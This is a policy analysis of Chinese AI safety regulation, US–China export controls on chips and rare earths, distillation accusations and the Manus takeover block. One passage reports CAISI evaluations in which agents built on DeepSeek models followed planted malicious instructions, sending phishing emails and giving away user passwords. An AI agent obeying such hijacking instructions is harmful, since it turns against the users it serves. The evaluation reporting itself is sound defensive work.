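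American laboratories worry about many of the same dangers. But the framework is guidance, so a company that ignores its advice to check safety during training breaks no law. Its principles make promoting innovation the first priority, and preventing risk the starting point and goal of governance. Regulators are to use "sandboxes", as Britain's financial regulator does, and let companies make some mistakes in them without punishment.

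Other parts of the framework would be unusual in an American safety document. It lists foreign export controls as a safety risk because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a South Korean commentary, points out that the framework also covers threats to state ideology, and that its principles for trustworthy AI include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides.

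The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", as CSET's translators note. A Chinese document on AI *anquan* can therefore cover a model that escapes its operators' control, a chatbot that criticises the Communist Party and an American ban on chip sales. Foreign readers who take every mention of the word as concern about catastrophic risk will overestimate that concern.

### Are companies testing for these dangers?

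Chinese researchers are studying frontier AI safety more. Concordia counted 57 papers on the subject in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The exact increase, roughly 60%, means little because the numbers are small and compare two single months, but Concordia's conclusion that research has grown substantially is reasonable.

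Companies disclose much less. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* reports Concordia's finding that only five of China's ten leading developers published safety evaluation results alongside any release in the past year. Anthropic had earlier counted three of 13. Disclosure may have improved, although the two counts use different lists of companies.

A count by the research firm SemiAnalysis gives a far lower figure. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the firm examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It found safety results for 31 of them, and only nine models had results by launch day. Both findings can be true because Concordia counts any developer that publishes results for at least one release in a year. SemiAnalysis also included models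 from as early as 2021, before most people had heard of frontier models.

SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. Companies may have run such tests privately, but China's binding rules do not require them to test for dangerous capabilities or publish the results.

Some AI companies outside China also have poor safety practices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to China's DeepSeek, America's xAI and France's Mistral. Mistral came last, although it is based in the European Union, which has the strictest AI law.

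China has unusually few independent safety researchers. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* says that independent groups have "basically no money", and blames charity laws that favour state-approved causes and make foreign funding difficult. Most safety research takes place in universities and state-backed institutions. The Shanghai AI Lab, which also builds its own models, accounts for about one in ten of the papers in Concordia's database. Researchers there can do good work, but they are badly placed to tell the government that it is moving too fast.

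### Where the government's aims conflict

Beijing wants political control, safety and a strong AI industry. One rule can serve all three aims. Requiring labels on fake videos, for instance, helps people avoid fraud, helps censors trace rumours and may make the public more willing to use AI. The aims are easier to tell apart when they conflict.

Political control delayed the industry in 2023. Beijing accepted that delay, and it still accepts the burden of content testing. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites a study which found that officials increasingly build political requirements into technical standards, so developers have to consider them while designing a model. However, regulators also require models to answer ordinary questions, which suggests that they do not want censorship to make Chinese chatbots useless.

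State control can also hinder safety. Z.ai, a Beijing company, kept a public list of software flaws found by its GLM-5.3 model. It later removed the list and said it would publish future findings through state databases, according to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. Z.ai said it had listed only flaws that were already public, which weakens the case for withholding them until they are fixed. Foreign defenders must now rely more on the Chinese state for information about flaws in software they also use.

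Safety and industrial growth conflict most clearly over open-weight models. Framework 3.0 acknowledges that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that its developer cannot fix every copy. Zhao adds that the Interim Measures might not apply to a company that only publishes its weights, because it may not be providing a service to the public. A rule that closed this gap would make the models safer to release, but it could slow the part of the industry in which China does best.

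So far, China has usually favored growth in this conflict. Sheehan says that, as of July 2026, the tests companies submitted to the CAC did not cover hacking. That has started to change. During a CAC campaign that month, the company MiniMax had to add safeguards against generating malicious code. Sheehan expects regulators to add hacking tests to the existing system, which would be easier than creating a new one, as American officials had to do after Mythos. If they do, a system China built mainly for censorship could become useful for safety.

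### How much can outsiders know?

Nobody outside the Chinese leadership can say exactly how it ranks these aims, and official statements do not settle the matter. In September 2026, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that China gives equal emphasis to development and security, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). But Framework 3.0, published the day before, puts innovation first. A major state-affiliated think tank had earlier ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The government may have become more worried since then, or the think tank may disagree with the framework.

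Outsiders also read the same statements differently. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues in the firm's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes the risks seriously but rejects the idea that Chinese progress is itself the danger. On this view, an angry response to an American safety proposal may be poor evidence of what Chinese officials think of the risk. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) is more sceptical. It supports scientific dialogue but warns that the Party's political goals constrain Chinese companies and researchers, and that parts of the Party's idea of safety would be unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

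Secrecy would matter most after an accident. Colville notes that Chinese companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but need not tell the public. American federal law does not generally require public disclosure either, although OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed several incidents voluntarily. Schaefer thinks that Beijing might respond to a major AI incident as it did to Covid-19, by withholding information. The absence of reported disasters in China is therefore weak evidence that none have occurred.

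The best evidence of Beijing's intent comes from decisions that require it to give up something it wants. The 2023 delays showed that it would slow its companies to keep control of political content. A Chinese model as good at hacking as Mythos would test whether Beijing would also slow them for safety. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that such a model will exist by February 2027. Sheehan predicts that the government would first use the model to repair its own systems, then give companies access, and eventually allow an open-weight release.

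Even a long delay in releasing the weights could reflect either concern for other countries or Beijing's need to protect its own networks. Its decision once those networks were secure would be a clearer sign of its motive. If it still kept the weights private because foreign hospitals and power grids remained vulnerable, it would be giving up sales and influence mainly for other countries' safety.

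## How can a regulation be used against a rival?

A measure that protects a country's own people often hurts its rival too. The harm may be accidental, or it may be the reason for the rule, as in Smuha's "competition by regulation". Outsiders would struggle to tell which was true if, for example, Beijing withheld a powerful model.

### Five ways to use a rule

A state can deny its rival an input, usually through export controls, which require sellers to get a licence before sending listed goods or technology abroad. The United States controls exports of advanced AI chips, and China controls exports of minerals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need.

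A state can also close its own market to a rival. It can ban the rival's AI models, which deprives it of customers, or block its takeovers of domestic companies, which denies it technology and skilled staff.

Some rules reach companies in third countries. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) points out that when President Trump renewed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties applied to foreign companies that might have no presence in the United States. The threat was serious because those companies depended on a financial network centred on the United States. Similar rules now apply to AI. In November 2026, the Commerce Department said American suppliers would need permission to sell advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* quotes a Chinese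 spokesman accusing Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security".

A technical standard can put a rival at a disadvantage without naming it. Suppose a law required every AI developer to filter users' requests for dangerous content. A company that runs its model on its own servers could easily add a filter, but a company that publishes its model's weights could not enforce one, because users run the model on their own machines. The law would therefore hurt China's open-weight developers most.

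That example is hypothetical, and clear cases in AI are hard to find. But American officials see standards as part of the contest. When CAISI published its first tests of DeepSeek's models in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed "setting the standards" among the ways his department would keep the United States ahead.

A government can investigate a rival's companies and offer to stop in exchange for a concession. The trade deal that Trump and Xi Jinping reached in October 2025 covered China's investigations of American chip companies, according to Fortune (2025). Investigations are useful in bargaining because officials can open or drop them without changing any law, and the uncertainty hurts the company in the meantime.

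A government can also bargain with a measure it has not yet taken. American companies need a licence to supply controlled goods to foreign organisations on the US Entity List. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the list, but the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. If those companies threatened American security, progress in diplomacy did not remove the threat.

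### Weaponized interdependence

A state with authority over a hub in an economic network can turn other countries' dependence on that hub against them. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call this "weaponized interdependence". They argue that economic networks tend to concentrate in a few hubs, since each new user gains most by joining the hub that everyone else already uses. They disagree with the many scholars who used to expect trade to discourage coercion because countries that depend on each other both lose when trade stops.

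A state that controls a hub can cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect") and watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect"). The panopticon was Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could observe every inmate.

Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. By 2016, about 11,000 financial institutions in more than 200 countries used it. If the United States and its allies agree, they can make SWIFT hand over information and exclude a country's banks. On the internet, the United States can only monitor. Much of the world's traffic passes through American hubs, and American agencies can demand information from the companies that run them, but no American institution has the authority to cut another country off.

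A state therefore needs legal authority over the hub, and the laws and agencies to use that authority. A state with a large market can bar foreign companies from selling there, but a state that controls a hub can also disrupt trade between other countries.

Farrell and Newman studied finance and the internet, and mentioned supply chains only briefly. They thought their theory was unlikely to fit commodities with many suppliers. But parts of the AI supply chain have very few suppliers, so a buyer who loses access to one has few alternatives. Nvidia, an American company, sells more than 85% of AI chips, and China refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and many electronic parts.

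AI services also make surveillance easier. When people use a model through an app or an API, their questions go to the servers of whoever runs it. American companies can detect distillation because they see this traffic. American lawmakers worry about the same access when the servers are in China.

Neither effect applies much to open-weight models, because the developer cannot monitor or cut off someone who runs a downloaded copy. By publishing their weights, Chinese companies have given up some potential leverage in exchange for users.

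### Rare earths

China's mineral controls show how a state can use a chokepoint and then bargain with it. Beijing introduced them in several stages:

| Announced | What China restricted | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users or for military purposes | In force |
| December 2024 | All exports to the United States of dual-use gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, with stricter checks on graphite | Suspended until January 27, 2027 |
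| April 2025 | Exports of seven rare earths | In force |
| October 2025 | Exports of five more rare earths, related equipment and know-how, and some foreign-made goods | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |

Many observers saw China's December 2024 measures as retaliation for President Biden's tighter chip controls, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The April 2025 controls came as tensions rose over Trump's global tariffs.

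The October package went much further. It covered products with even traces of certain rare earths, according to Bloomberg's *China Formalizes Rare Earth Curbs Suspension After Trade Truce* (2025). Skillings (2026) adds that it was also meant to apply to goods that foreign factories made with Chinese materials or Chinese rare-earth technology. Under these rules, a South Korean company might have needed Beijing's permission to sell a motor to a customer in Germany.

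Jones Day's *BIS suspends Affiliates Rule, China pauses rare earth export controls* (2025) compares part of China's export control package to the American Affiliates Rule, which extended US export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies. China had adopted a kind of rule that it criticises the United States for using.

After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China suspended the October package for a year and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule. Pillsbury's *China suspends export controls* takes this as a sign that Beijing is willing to link export controls to trade talks. In November 2026, China extended the suspension by only two months, according to Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The suspension now ends on January 10, the same day the current trade truce expires.

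China has treated the military and civilian restrictions differently. It kept the ban on exports for American military use throughout the truce, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, pointed out to VOA. That ban has an obvious security purpose. China has imposed and lifted the ban on civilian sales in step with the trade talks.

Zhou Mi, a Chinese trade researcher, said in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) that China's export controls safeguard national security and that suspending some of them showed goodwill. Both statements may be sincere, but if Beijing can suspend a restriction to show goodwill, it probably does not consider that restriction essential to its security.

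In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Paul Triolo argues that both governments have overdone this kind of pressure, and that escalation hurts companies and allies without creating stable leverage. The rare-earth episode only partly supports him. China's October package helped it win a real concession, the suspension of the Affiliates Rule. But the truce needs constant renewal, and American officials are urging other countries to find new mineral suppliers. Triolo warns that they cannot do so quickly or painlessly, so China's chokepoint may remain useful for years.

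### Limits on Chinese AI models

The United States has not banned Chinese AI models for the general public. It has relied on narrower measures, including limits on what the government may buy, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou Zhou, 2026).

Congress enacted the clearest restriction in the annual defence act for 2026. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* describes a ban that covers AI from DeepSeek and from High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind it. It also applies to AI that contractors use in their defence work. According to the law firm Freshfields in *AI supply chain and security*, the ban also covers successor models and may cover technology that High Flyer has supported or in which it indirectly owns a 20% stake.

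The proposed No Adversarial AI Act would create a public list of AI from companies associated with China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and require agencies across the executive branch to remove those products. ExecutiveGov reports that agencies could seek exceptions for research, testing and critical work.

Supporters of the bill give several security reasons, including reports that DeepSeek stores American users' data in China. According to PYMNTS, a senior US official also concluded that the company may be supporting China's military and intelligence services.

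In one test, CAISI researchers tried to "hijack" AI agents by planting malicious instructions meant to divert them from their users' tasks. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as agents running on leading American models. In the simulation, some sent phishing emails or gave away users' passwords. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

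The same announcement contained commercial claims, including that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. Lutnick said the results showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The tests covered only one Chinese company's models, so they could not support a conclusion about all foreign AI.

A later test showed that Chinese models differ a good deal. In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported that publicly available hijacking attacks never succeeded against this Chinese model. It resisted tailored attacks better than other open-weight models but not as well as closed American ones. GLM-5.2 also refused most openly malicious hacking requests.

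Its other results were worse. It answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did, and it refused none of ten tasks that involved building attacks on software. CAISI adds the usual caveat that users can get around an open-weight model's safeguards, which is equally true of American open-weight models.

### The dispute over distillation

Companies often use distillation to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. The American complaint is that Chinese companies distil American models without permission and on a very large scale.

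In 2024, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security. OpenAI and Anthropic made broader accusations in early 2026. The White House alleged "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" in an April memo, and the Chinese embassy called the allegation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. The US also sent a cable asking its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*.

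On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They alleged that the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the pieces of text that models process, in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that the agencies listed the models each company had targeted and explained how it had disguised its requests. The agencies also said the Chinese government was probably aware of the extraction.

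China rejected the accusations the next day, according to the Associated Press (2026). Reuters later reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans in July. They were right that it is standard, and it is not itself illegal. But their defence does not address OpenAI's and Anthropic's restrictions on using their models' outputs to build competitors, or the fact that a company has little reason to disguise requests it is free to make.

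The agencies called distillation the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement", according to CyberScoop. This is their broadest claim and the hardest to check. People familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one of several factors in China's progress. The number of requests shows that distillation happened on a large scale, but not how good the Chinese models would have been without it.

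The regulatory response to distillation should depend on how much damage it does. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting the practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If so, companies can solve part of the problem themselves. In October, Anthropic restricted users' ability to edit conversation history because some had used such edits to extract the model's reasoning.

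As of mid-October 2026, the US government had not put any of the companies on the Entity List over distillation. Listing them could deter them from breaking American companies' terms. It would also cut them off from American suppliers, which would hurt them even if they had stopped distilling.

### China's block on the Manus purchase

Manus is an AI agent that can browse the internet and write reports on its own. The company behind it, Butterfly Effect, began in China in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025, it moved to Singapore and laid off staff in China. The American company Meta bought it that December for about $2 billion.

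China's Commerce Ministry said in January 2026 that it would check whether the deal broke rules on foreign investment, technology transfers or export controls. Quartz (2026) reported that officials called the company's two founders to Beijing in March and then barred them from leaving the country. On April 27, the economic planning agency prohibited the purchase and ordered the companies to undo it, although Meta had already begun using the technology in its products.

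Kenneth Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, thinks China's block on Meta's purchase of Manus was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in the country's AI sector under investment rules from 2021 (Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*). The agency gave no reasons for its decision, according to WTOP's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reports that the review concerned data transfers and foreign ownership of services that operate in China. The second concern is odd because Manus had reportedly stopped serving China when it moved.

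China blocked Meta's acquisition of Manus less than a month before Trump visited Beijing. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reported that observers saw the decision as both a warning and a bargaining chip. It now seems less likely to have been a bargaining chip. Beijing suspended its mineral controls in return for American concessions, but it did not give up the block at the summit, and by August Meta was preparing to unwind the deal completely, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*.

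Manus became independent again on September 1. Later that month, it began assembling a team to build products for China, according to *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound* (Global Times, 2026). This suggests that the purpose of unwinding the acquisition was to keep a promising company, its founders and its technology within China's reach. The decision was also a warning to other founders that moving to Singapore might not free them to sell to an American buyer.

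### Protection or pretext?

Officials rarely admit that a security rule is meant to hurt a competitor, so outsiders have to infer its purpose from the rule itself. They can ask whether it treats similar products the same way, whether it is proportionate to the danger, and whether it would exist without the rival. Trade lawyers often ask versions of the first two questions.

A security rule can depend on a rival's existence without being a pretext, because the rival government's hostility may be what makes a product dangerous. One test is whether the rule would still make sense if that government were just as hostile but its companies posed no commercial threat. If so, commercial rivalry is probably not the main reason for the rule.

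#### The Pentagon's ban on DeepSeek

The American defence ban identifies models by developer, so it would cover a DeepSeek model that passed all of CAISI's tests but not an American company's model that was as weak as DeepSeek's. A military buyer has a reason to care about a model's origin, even if the ban looks like unequal treatment. Beijing may be able to pressure DeepSeek, and no set of tests can rule out a fault that someone has deliberately hidden.

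The ban's main purpose is proportionate because it covers defence work, where a hijacked agent could do serious damage, and leaves ordinary users unaffected. Its full scope is harder to justify. A contractor might have to investigate whether High Flyer indirectly owns a fifth of a small software supplier, even if that supplier's product never handles sensitive data. The concern about data stored in China also does not apply if the military runs a model on its own servers, as CAISI did when it tested GLM-5.2.

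Congress would probably want to keep a hostile state's software out of the US armed forces even if that state had no chance of leading in AI. The proposed No Adversarial AI Act suggests this, because it covers Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China, and those three have no frontier AI developers to hold back.

The defence ban therefore looks mainly like protection, though it is somewhat broader than necessary. A general ban on Chinese open-weight models would be harder to justify. It would exclude models that resist hijacking well, and people could still download American models and remove their safeguards.

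#### The Manus decision

Analysts cited in Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* (2026) said that China applies one legal framework to all cross-border investment and targets no country. This is hard to verify because no similar AI decision is public. The Chinese technology company Tencent was later in talks to become Manus's largest shareholder, according to Ekonomim's *2 milyar dolarlık Meta anlaşması çöktü*. If that deal went ahead, it would show that Beijing objected to the buyer rather than to a sale as such. But rules on foreign investment exist to treat foreign buyers differently, and the United States has such rules too.

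A bigger problem is that the ban may have been disproportionate. If the danger was a transfer of personal data, officials could have ordered Meta to keep Chinese users' data separate or delete it. Instead, they undid a completed purchase of a company that had already left China, and they reportedly kept its founders in the country. Without published reasons, nobody can check whether a milder order would have worked. If officials wanted to keep the technology and the people who built it, however, only a ban would have achieved that.

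Rivalry with the United States was probably a large part of the reason China blocked the deal between Meta and Manus. According to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*, China's planning agency said in April that it would examine foreign investment in Chinese AI companies more closely, particularly to curb American investment and acquisitions. Beijing might have accepted a buyer from a country it was not competing with.

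On this evidence, the Manus decision was mainly industrial policy. Beijing would reply that losing advanced technology to a rival threatens national security, and many American officials defend their own controls the same way. Under a definition that broad, almost any measure that helps a domestic industry counts as a security measure.

### When a rule serves both purposes

China's proposed export controls on AI models are harder to classify. On October 16, 2026, the government published a draft that would restrict or prohibit exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. It would restrict exports of the weights and source code of models trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger security, the economy or the public. The restriction would apply only to models that also have at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) or rank in the world's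 top ten on measures such as performance, usage and safety.

A Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the planned export curbs were meant to prevent attacks on infrastructure and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Those concerns are reasonable, and a licence gives officials a chance to stop a dangerous release.

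The draft would also give China a new way to apply pressure. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) calls the export-control catalogue a "toolbox of weaponizable dependencies". Until now, the catalogue has mostly held technologies for processing minerals and making magnets and batteries. While officials finish the rules, companies must already register exports of the 40 technologies and any transfer of control over one to a foreign owner, as happened when Meta bought Manus. Registration lets Beijing learn which foreign customers depend on Chinese AI before it decides what to restrict. This is some of the information that Farrell and Newman associate with control of a hub.

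The details support both explanations. Model size is a rough sign of capability and so of possible danger. A top-ten ranking is a poor sign of danger, because a model can drop out when competitors improve, even if it is no safer than before. The rankings also include safety, so a model could be restricted for being unusually safe. The draft exempts open-source technology that is already public, and it promises easier licensing for other open-source exports. These provisions protect China's popularity with foreign developers, but they may let through the models that are easiest to misuse.

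The officials who wrote the draft may sincerely want both safety and leverage, and different ministries may support it for different reasons. Examining each part of the rule separately is therefore more useful than looking for a single motive. A licence requirement for models that can attack power grids could be justified on safety grounds even if the top-ten test could not.

A government that often presents commercial measures as security measures makes its real warnings easier to dismiss. When Anthropic withheld Mythos because of its hacking ability, Beijing first treated the danger as American hype or a pretext for denying China access, according to Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society in DigiChina.

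A rule is more credible as a safety measure if a foreign company can comply by removing the danger. The United States could, for example, set a maximum success rate for hijacking attacks and let agencies buy any model that stays within it. DeepSeek could then qualify by improving its models, and GLM-5.2's results suggest that a Chinese company could meet at least some such standards. This would work less well for the armed forces, because a good score cannot rule out hidden faults in a model or future pressure from Beijing on its developer.

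## What have the controls on AI chips achieved?

American controls on AI chips have left China with much less computing power than it would otherwise have had. Chinese companies have made up part of the shortage by smuggling chips and renting others abroad, and in November 2026 the United States moved to restrict the renting too. The controls depend on how powerful a chip is and where its buyer is based, so a Chinese company cannot escape them by making its models safer.

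### From the first controls to the H200

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the export rules. In October 2022, it began requiring a licence to sell chips to China if they exceeded limits on how fast they calculated and how fast they exchanged data with other chips. It also restricted sales of the machines that make advanced chips. BIS has said it wanted to limit China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage".

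Nvidia kept selling to China by designing chips that fell just within the limits. Its A800 and H800 calculated about as fast as its best chips but exchanged data more slowly, and Chinese customers bought roughly 237,000 of them in a year, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. In October 2023, BIS replaced the limit on data exchange with one on "performance density", a chip's calculating power relative to its size. The new rules also extended licensing to 43 countries to make it harder for middlemen to send chips to China, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had only about 15% of the H200's calculating power but unusually fast memory, so it was poor for training models but very good for running them. China bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025.

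In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for chip exports to every country. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes exemptions for 18 allies and partners, caps on sales to many other countries, and a presumption against sales to the most sensitive ones. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive", according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026).

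The administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 but allowed them again that summer, after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. By then, China no longer wanted the chip, and Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025) reports that it banned the H20, citing security risks.

In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the much stronger H200, and BIS began to consider applications case by case the next month. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, Nvidia had to pay a 25% tariff as they passed through the country, and shipments to China could not exceed half of what American customers received. The cap has a security purpose because it keeps China's supply well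 below America's, but the tariff and the 15% payment do not, since they don't make the chips any less useful to the Chinese army.

### The rule on rented chips

None of these measures clearly stopped Chinese companies from paying to train their models in data centres outside China. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes much of the growth in their imports to Chinese demand for rented computing power.

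A 132-page rule on renting computing power to Chinese customers took effect on November 19, 2026. The Trump administration had earlier resisted such restrictions. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Huang had resigned the week before amid scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

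The rule mainly works through companies that supply chips. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of computing power to companies from certain countries. These are China, Macau, Russia, Iran and about 20 others, nearly all of them under American arms embargoes. Data centres that share their work over a network count as one.

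If a data centre in Japan rents 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to the Singapore branch of a Chinese company and wants to buy more chips, its supplier must apply for a licence. The branch counts as Chinese because its parent company is in China, and 1,000 H100s exceed the threshold. BIS expects suppliers to find out how a data centre checks its customers and who owns them. If the data centre refuses to explain, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also covers customers that train models on a Chinese company's behalf, so hiring a middleman would not avoid the licence requirement.

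The rule continues to apply after the sale. If the Japanese data centre bought its chips for local customers and began renting them to a Chinese company two years later, it would need permission then.

Nearly all shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, regardless of who will use them, because American officials think smugglers are especially likely to divert chips there. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent company are exempt if the exporter reports its shipments each month (National Law Review, 2026).

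Data centres that already rent more than the threshold to companies from listed countries have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, though Katten points out that, under the wording of the rule's introduction, these seem to need a licence after 90 days too. The rule also does not cover data centres inside the United States, since chips there have never left the country, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Texas that it could no longer rent in Malaysia.

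### How low is the threshold?

TPP stands for total processing performance. To calculate it, BIS multiplies the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives just under 758, so a data centre crosses the threshold when it rents out its 758th H100. It takes fewer of the newer chips:

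| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The new limit counts rented capacity rather than purchases, but it is clearly strict.

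The rule's threshold is also far below what a frontier developer needs. Even at full speed, 758 H100s would take about two years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The rule will therefore affect many companies that only run models or train small ones. But a low threshold makes evasion harder. A company that wanted 100,000 chips would have to split its order among more than 130 unconnected data centres to stay below it. Training one large model that way would be very difficult, and networking the sites together would make them count as one.

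### Can BIS regulate a service?

When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, the chips stay there. BIS used to advise that its rules did not cover such rentals because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology", as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out.

BIS also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it power over remote access. The bill's sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, told Congress that existing controls did not apply to it. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law. A court might take BIS's support for the bill as a sign that the agency knew it lacked the power.

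BIS now says it has restricted some rentals since 2023. A rule from that year required a licence for chips sent abroad "for an entity" based in China, and BIS reads this as covering chips for a data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power. It is encouraging companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deals contestable. As recently as April 2026, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) described renting foreign chips to Chinese customers as generally permitted. The industry had begun to adjust before the new rule appeared. Nvidia told data centres in early November that at least 51% of their business must come from companies outside China, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*.

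The restrictions on new shipments are probably the safest in court, because BIS has long controlled goods based on how the buyer will use them. It is much less clear whether BIS can require a Malaysian company to get a licence to keep serving a customer with chips the company already owns. BIS argues that a change in how someone uses a chip counts as a new transfer, but WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition existing data centres would be breaking.

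Many data centres will probably comply regardless. Non-compliance with the rule could bring "future export restrictions", and few data centres can do without Nvidia's next chips.

### How much computing power does China have?

Researchers compare different chips by converting them to "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s that could calculate at the same speed. ChinaTalk divides China's supply by source:

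| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much computing power China's models need, also came to about 2.8 million. That would be roughly an eighth of the world's supply.

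Epoch AI's figures look lower because they measure different things. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, customs and production records suggest that about 10% of the computing power added since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States.

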